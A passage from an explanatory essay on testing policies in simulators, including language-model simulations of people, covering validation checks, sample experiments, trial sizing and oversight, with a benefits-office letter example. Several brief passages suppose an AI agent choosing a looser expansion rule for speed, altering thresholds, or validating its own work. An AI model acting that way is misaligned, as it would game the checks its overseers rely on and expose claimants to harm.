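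Even when people run the simulations, agent-based models used in policymaking often lack adequate documentation, according to *The Transparency Imperative* (Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues, 2025), which examined 34 publications about such models. Without documentation, outsiders cannot check a model before it is used or find out later why a policy failed. The modellers may then be the only people able to justify a policy decision, although officials are responsible for it.

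### Who bears the error

An average effect of −1 point can include a much larger loss for a minority. Suppose one claimant in ten reads the office's language poorly, and the severe warning puts off 21 per cent of this group but only 1 per cent of everyone else. If the warning also brings in 2 per cent of each group, attendance rises by 1 point among fluent readers and falls by 19 points among the rest, from 50 to 31 per cent. The simulator predicts a 2-point gain for everyone, so it is off by 1 point for the majority and 21 points for the minority.

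The agent may have little chance of learning this from its data, because the data contain few records of small groups and none of people who avoid the office. A language model that plays claimants may also have learned less about such people. The phone-assistant tests with different dialects showed how much the gap between simulated and real users can vary.

Simulation can even make a neglected group look well studied. A live trial with 1,000 claimants per letter would include about 100 poor readers for each letter, and its estimate for them would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. An interval that wide would show that the group needed more attention. A simulation with a million claimants per letter includes 100,000 simulated poor readers for each and gives an interval of 1.6 to 2.4 points, which makes the question look settled.

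The foot-and-mouth model's accuracy also varied by region. Tildesley and colleagues measured it by an odds ratio, which is higher when a simulated epidemic better identifies the farms that report infection. In Cumbria, the worst-hit area, the ratio was 1.91 against the real epidemic and 1.93 against another simulated one, so the model did about as well as its own randomness allowed. In England outside Cumbria and Devon, the corresponding ratios were 9.01 and 17.64. The model was still useful there, but it fell much further short of that limit, and an analyst who checked it only in Cumbria would have missed the gap.

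A simulator can leave out some of the people a policy affects because its score doesn't count them. The 2009 reassessment judged each culling policy by the number of farms that lost animals and the length of the epidemic. The National Audit Office estimates that tourism and its suppliers lost between 4.5 and 5.4 billion pounds, because closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses kept visitors away. Farmers received compensation for slaughtered animals, but rural businesses had no right to compensation for lost trade. A hotel owner could lose a season's income under a policy that scored well on both measures, even if the model predicted the outcome for every farm correctly.

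## What should happen between a simulated result and a full rollout?

An agent that finds a promising policy in a simulator should run several checks before applying it to everyone, starting with those that are harmless and use few resources. The first four checks in the table need only old records and computing time. Shadow mode uses live cases without acting on them, and only the last two checks expose real people to the new policy.

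| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the error that would matter | A plan to measure the wrong outcome | Harms nobody thought of |
| Test the simulator on past interventions it was not fitted to | Errors on changes like earlier ones | Errors on changes unlike any before |
| Compare it with a no-effect prediction and a simple regression | A simulator that adds nothing | Whether its advantage carries over to the new policy |
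| Try rival models | A result that depends on one assumption | Mechanisms missing from every model |
| Run the policy in shadow mode | Software faults, odd cases, unexpected volumes | How people respond |
| Run a limited randomised trial | The real effect on the people in it | Crowding, slow effects and rare harms |
| Expand in stages, with stopping rules fixed in advance | Problems that appear only at scale | Harm that appears after the last stage |

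### Checks on paper

The severe warning letter shows what the paper checks can do. The simulator predicts that the letter will raise interview attendance by 2 percentage points, but it actually lowers attendance by 1 point because some claimants give up when they read it.

A usable claim would be that replacing the current letter with the severe warning will raise attendance at first interviews by at least 1 point over the next six months. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls for this kind of precision from researchers, including about when a conclusion holds and how far it generalises. The office should also write down the error it most wants to avoid. If that error is lowering attendance among people who read the office's language poorly, a trial has to record who they are, because the overall average may not show the drop.

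The office has tried only the mild warning, and the simulator's prediction for it was off by a tenth of a point. The simulator passes the test on past interventions, but this is weak evidence that it can predict the effect of a much harsher letter. An office with records of several letters could test that kind of extrapolation by fitting the simulator to the milder ones and predicting the effect of the harshest.

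Many developers don't test their simulations against past interventions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that 22 of the 35 studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied mainly on whether the simulation seemed believable. It adds that researchers tend to confuse validating the simulated individuals with validating the whole simulation. A newer benchmark, *GPS-Bench* (2026), instead scores simulated policy actors against what the real ones did. It reports every score beside a trivial baseline and estimates how much the model could have known in advance.

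If a baseline that predicts no effect would have been more accurate than the simulator for past letters, the office has no reason to budget for the 2-point gain the simulator predicts. Another baseline, a simple regression on severity, would extend the mild warning's real gain of 0.4 points to 1.6 points for a letter four times as severe. That doesn't independently confirm the simulator's result, because both predictions assume that a harsher warning brings in more people.

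A rival model that drops that assumption and includes people whom warnings discourage can fit the data on the mild warning about equally well, yet predict a loss of 1 point for the severe one. As with the two epidemic models, the agent can use the disagreement to decide what to measure. Interviews with a few dozen claimants could show whether anyone gives up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that such checks should be required before drawing conclusions. When language models simulate the people, the rival models should include versions that use other prompts and other language models.

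### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives every live case and records what it would do, while decisions still follow the current policy. This is a good test of the software. It can reveal whether the agent would choose the wrong language for some claimants, write to people who have already attended, or send a month's letters on one day.

Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the new letter, because nobody receives it. Suppose the agent would keep the current letter for 90 per cent of claimants and send the new one, a severe warning, to the rest. The office can compare predicted with actual attendance for the 90 per cent, who would get the current letter either way. For the other 10 per cent, it learns only how they respond to the current letter.

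### Why a shop that sells out doesn't learn about larger orders

Shops have the same problem with their sales records. If a shop orders 10 sandwiches a day and sells them all, the record is the same whether demand was 10 or 30. If demand falls to 6, four sandwiches are left over and the shop knows that evening. A model refitted every night to the sales data will therefore detect a fall in demand but not a rise.

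Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, ask when an operator in this position should pay for more data. Their operator runs many similar units, such as shops, using the policy that works best in a simulator. The simulator described the past correctly, but something it doesn't record, such as the mix of customers, may have drifted since. The operator has four strategies:

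- **Never refit.** Keep using the policy from the original simulator.
- **Refit from operating data.** Update the simulator regularly with the results of the actions in use.
- **Explore everywhere.** Let any unit try a different action at any time.
- **Experiment on a sample.** Assign actions at random to some units for a period fixed in advance, and leave the other units alone.

Parikh and colleagues treat these four strategies as settings of one budget, which limits the loss the simulator predicts from trying actions it doesn't recommend. The budget is zero for the first two strategies, unlimited for exploration and finite for an experiment. The real loss can exceed the budget if the simulator is wrong about those actions.

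If nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, no strategy beats never refitting. Refitting also doesn't help if the drift affects only an action that nobody takes, but then the loss grows with the square of the time. Suppose the current action earns 10 pounds a day more than an untried one, but the untried one improves by 1 pound for every day the operator stays with the current action. They are equal after 10 days. Over the following 100 days, the best plan is to switch after 50, which earns 50 × 50 = 2,500 pounds more than never switching. Over 200 days, the difference is 100 × 100 = 10,000 pounds. Refitting every night doesn't reduce this loss, because no night's data include the untried action.

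Refitting can still reveal a change indirectly. If the operator knows how each type of customer responds to every order size, and only the mix of types has changed, sales at the order sizes in use may be enough to work out the new mix and the best order. Even if several mixes fit the data, a test wastes money when they all lead to the same order. Parikh and colleagues find that a test can be worth its cost either when the mixes that fit the data lead to different orders or when the drift continues and refitting lags behind it.

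Finding an invisible change always has a price. Until someone tries the affected action, the records look the same whether or not it has changed, so no analysis of them can tell the difference. If nothing has changed, each try loses money. The result is a minimum cost for any method of detection:

expected loss if nothing has changed ≥ loss per try × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a larger order loses at least 20 pounds when demand is unchanged, a method that detects 80 per cent of real changes and raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time has an expected loss of at least 15 pounds. The actual loss is usually much higher, because one day's sales are noisy and the operator needs many tries. A budget that limits this loss also limits the chance of detecting a change.

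### The vending-machine test

Parikh and colleagues tried the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each machine received one of six order quantities, and demand could be low, medium or high. The researchers varied how fast demand shifted, how many zones it affected and how much of the change was visible in sales. They also varied the cost of ordering too much by changing how long unsold goods stayed saleable and how much disposal cost.

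When such mistakes were cheap, extra data hardly mattered. No strategy earned over 1 per cent more profit than never refitting when demand shifted in two zones, or over about 4 per cent more when it shifted in all nine. The table shows the percentage difference in profit between each strategy and never refitting when mistakes were expensive. The two columns for hidden rises give medians over five speeds of change.

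| Strategy | Hidden rise in two zones | Hidden rise in all zones | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit from operating data | +16.0 | +50.9 | +0.7 |
| Experiment on a sample | +11.1 | +72.0 | −1.1 |
| Explore, favouring uncertain actions | −5.4 | +34.8 | −26.4 |
| Explore, partly at random | −42.4 | +49.7 | −94.7 |

Refitting did best when the rise affected two zones, but experimenting had the highest median when the rise affected all nine, because the test results then applied to every zone. Experimenting also lost little when nothing had changed. It usually earned about 2 per cent less than refitting, close to the 1.4 to 1.8 per cent loss predicted in simulation. Exploration lost far more, because any machine could be trying a bad order on any day.

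Exploration could also bankrupt the business. This was tested in a smaller fleet of 27 machines with a daily fee. When few machines changed, the version that favours uncertain actions led to bankruptcy in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for the experiment and 7 per cent for refitting. When many machines changed, all the strategies led to bankruptcy in 20 to 26 per cent of runs, so the choice of strategy mattered little.

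The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test, and at what price, than for choosing the test. In the worlds with a widespread hidden rise, tests placed at random did as well as those the simulator ranked highest. The value of an experiment depended on how long the change lasted. In the fleet of 27, experimenting beat refitting by 25 per cent after a single lasting shift, by 2 per cent when demand reversed every 256 days, and not at all when it reversed every 128 days.

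The comparison probably understates how well exploration can perform. The researchers tuned the experiment on some of the worlds in every group, but used one setting of each exploration method throughout, and tuned the version that favours uncertain actions only where mistakes caused small losses. The results are also all simulated, and one machine's stock never affects another machine's customers. Still, exploration caused huge losses when nothing had changed, which is a good reason not to let an agent try new actions on the public whenever it likes.

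### From a small trial to everyone

The severe warning is suitable for an experiment on a sample because a mistake matters and results from some claimants will help the office decide for the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 percentage points, the office needs about 9,800 people per letter. If it invites 4,000 people a month and randomly assigns each one of the two letters, the trial takes about five months. Because the severe warning actually lowers attendance by 1 percentage point, the trial will cause about 98 missed interviews, compared with 480 if the office sent the warning to everyone for a year.

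The office's rule for expanding matters as much as the size of the trial. If the office expands unless the new letter is significantly worse, the harmful letter will pass in about 71 per cent of trials, because a loss of 1 point is hard to distinguish from chance. If it expands only when the new letter is significantly better, the harmful letter will pass about once in 2,500 trials. An agent that prioritises speed will choose the looser rule, so people should set the rule before the trial starts.

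A trial of this size can still miss important effects. A harm that affects one recipient in 10,000 has about a 38 per cent chance of not occurring among 9,800 people. If severe letters make more people phone, staff may be able to handle the calls during the trial but not when everyone gets a severe letter. The office could therefore increase the share of invitations that use the severe letter from half to three quarters and then to nearly all, and pause if the average phone wait exceeds ten minutes or attendance among poor readers falls by 5 points.

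Parikh and colleagues' experiments always run for their full planned period. An office dealing with people needs to be able to stop early, but checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. The office can accept some false alarms about harm, since going back to the old letter does little damage. It should use a stricter threshold for claiming success, or wait until the planned end. The agent should not be able to change the thresholds or continue after a stop.

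After the rollout, the office could keep 5 per cent of claimants on the old letter. When the agent blamed a fall in attendance on a bad month, it had only its simulator for comparison. Claimants who still get the old letter would go through the same month, which makes them a fair comparison. With 200 such people a month, the office would probably detect a loss of 3 points within a year but not a loss of 1, so this group can't replace the trial.

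### How much evidence a change needs

The evidence an office needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let G be the benefit if the change works, L the loss if it fails and p the probability that it works. Acting has a positive expected value if:

p > L / (G + L)

L = monthly harm × months until the office notices and reverses it + permanent harm

Suppose the severe warning, if it works, adds 80 attended interviews a month for a year, or 960 in total. If it fails, it reduces attendance by 40 interviews a month, and the office takes six months to notice and replace it. L is then 240 and the threshold is 20 per cent. If the office doesn't notice during the year, L is 480 and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A trial is still better than an immediate rollout, because it puts fewer interviews at risk and shows whether the warning works.

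Now suppose the agent proposes a change in eligibility that would require claimants to answer an annual check within 14 days or lose their benefit. The simulator predicts that nearly everyone who is still entitled will answer. If the rule works, it saves 1 million pounds a year. If it fails, people who are in hospital or can't read the letter lose their income. Say this does 200,000 pounds of harm a month for nine months, plus 7.2 million pounds from lost homes and illness that back payments can't undo. L is then 9 million pounds, and the office would need to be 90 per cent sure that the rule will work.

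None of the simulations of people discussed so far got even the direction of an effect right that often. The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses, and the office may reasonably refuse to trade one claimant's home for a saving elsewhere.

The office could test the rule without taking anyone's benefit away by sending the eligibility check to 10,000 claimants and continuing to pay even those who don't answer. Suppose 600 don't answer in time, and officers investigate 100 of them at random and find nine still entitled. The rule would have wrongly cut off about 54 people, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 30 to 100. The true number could be lower, because some of them might have answered if their money had depended on it. The test also can't show what happens to people who lose their income. But it would disprove a claim that fewer than one in 100 of those cut off are entitled.

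If the office goes ahead anyway, the longer harm takes to appear, the slower the rollout should be. If the first evictions appear after six months, 3,600 people would already have lost their benefit at a rate of 600 a month, compared with 120 at 20 a month. The office could watch for earlier signs, such as rent arrears, and require an officer to reach each person before payments stop. With the letter, the office knows attendance within weeks and can go back to the old wording the next day.

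### An emergency that nobody can stage

A randomised trial isn't always possible. For example, a university can't stage bomb threats at half of its graduation ceremonies. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with the five people mainly responsible for emergency planning and crisis communication at one university. It is one of the few published cases in which officials changed real procedures after using simulated people.

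The first version simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff doubted it was useful, because nobody could compare it with real conversations in private groups. The researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which takes place in public every year. A language model determined where each simulated person wanted to go and what they told others, and fixed rules moved them through the stadium.

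Mistakes in the early versions prompted the staff to share knowledge they hadn't mentioned in interviews. When all the simulated students walked at the same speed, one planner asked about people with disabilities. In May 2025, the researchers watched the real ceremony and found that more than half of those present were family and friends. The simulation had no families, but the worst congestion occurred where students went to find them. The next version had nearly 13,000 people, including families, and the staff judged that its ordinary exit matched what they saw every year.

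They then used it to compare emergency plans. Moving the volunteer coordinators, one of the staff's main initial ideas, made little difference. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut by 23 per cent the time it took 80 per cent of people to leave. The university sent that idea to a feasibility review. It adopted two others: training coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and using different procedures for different emergencies. Volunteers also watched recordings of an earlier version of the simulation in training.

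Li and colleagues present their simulator as a planning aid rather than a forecast, which is right because the evidence for it is thin. The researchers added families after watching the 2025 ceremony and then compared the new version with the same ceremony, so the match doesn't show whether the model can predict other events. A calm exit is also weak evidence about how frightened people behave. The study didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

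The adopted changes are still sensible. Training coordinators to look beyond their own section costs little and would probably do no harm if the simulation were wrong. Rebuilding part of a stadium costs more, and it got a separate review. But the staff did rely on a prediction when they dropped another possible exit, behind the stage, because it was slower in the simulation. A wrong ranking could make them reject a good plan without anyone finding out.

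*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that lets planners move exits, change announcements and introduce threats while the simulation runs. In a trial, five preparedness professionals used it to compare alternatives and found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't recognised.

### The case against strict validation

Some researchers think accurate prediction is the wrong standard for these models. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, observed that the main models in combat analysis were almost entirely unvalidated and that most could never be adequately validated. He nevertheless identified six legitimate uses for such models.

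Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, makes a similar argument about language-model simulations. In many policy problems, people disagree about what the problem is, and nobody can know the right answer in advance. Users who treat a simulation as a forecast will judge it by its accuracy, a standard it can't meet. Chen would rather they vary the assumptions and see which ones change the result. Differences between runs show where the outcome is uncertain.

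Thomas Schelling's segregation model is her example of a model that is useful even though it doesn't forecast what will happen in any city. Simulated residents moved when too few of their neighbours were like them, and strong segregation appeared even when they had only a mild preference for similar neighbours. The model shows that segregation is possible without strong prejudice.

This argument is convincing when a simulation is used only to show that something could go wrong, which is the weakest claim a simulation can support. One simulated family blocking an aisle is enough reason to check the aisle. But the argument doesn't justify using an untested model to claim that a plan is safe or better than another. Chen concedes that exploration can create false confidence as easily as real insight.

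Even without a trial, the university could gather some evidence. It could run drills, compare the simulation with next year's ceremony before adjusting the simulation, and check whether trained coordinators act differently. If none of this is possible and a mistake could do permanent harm, officials may still have to act, but they should choose a plan that works tolerably in every model they find plausible.

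### Three preconditions for use in policy

Technical checks don't settle whether an office should simulate people at all, or who answers for the result. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that a simulation of a crowd can help planners evacuate it or help an attacker harm it. They propose three preconditions:

1. Don't treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.
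2. Don't simulate populations without their participation.
3. Don't simulate without accountability.

Historical records of a marginalised group partly reflect how institutions treated it, so a simulator that matches those records may present the effects of past discrimination as traits of the group. Once officials cite the result, developers may calibrate later models to it. Luo and colleagues argue that simulations of marginalised groups should have no significant role in decisions unless developers check them against what the communities report, involve the communities in producing the data, and disclose which differences within the group the model can't capture.

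People affected by the annual check have to be involved before the model is built. They would help choose its scenarios and outcomes, and might add "lost their home" to a list that contained only savings. They would later receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to challenge them.

A divergence between the model and a community's account is a reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show which is wrong. People can be wrong about what they would do, as when they intend to vote but don't. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat any divergence as a failure of the model.

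Accountability requires a record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people harmed by the decision need a way to contest it. Luo and colleagues also call on developers to publish and update reports on how they built and tested each simulation and how others have used it, including the failures.

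An AI agent that proposes a policy, builds the simulator, runs the test and writes the report breaks the rule on independent validation by default. The benefits office would need someone else to choose the past interventions for the test and hide the results of those interventions from the agent. It would also need a named official who can refuse the rollout and who answers to any claimant whose payments stop by mistake.
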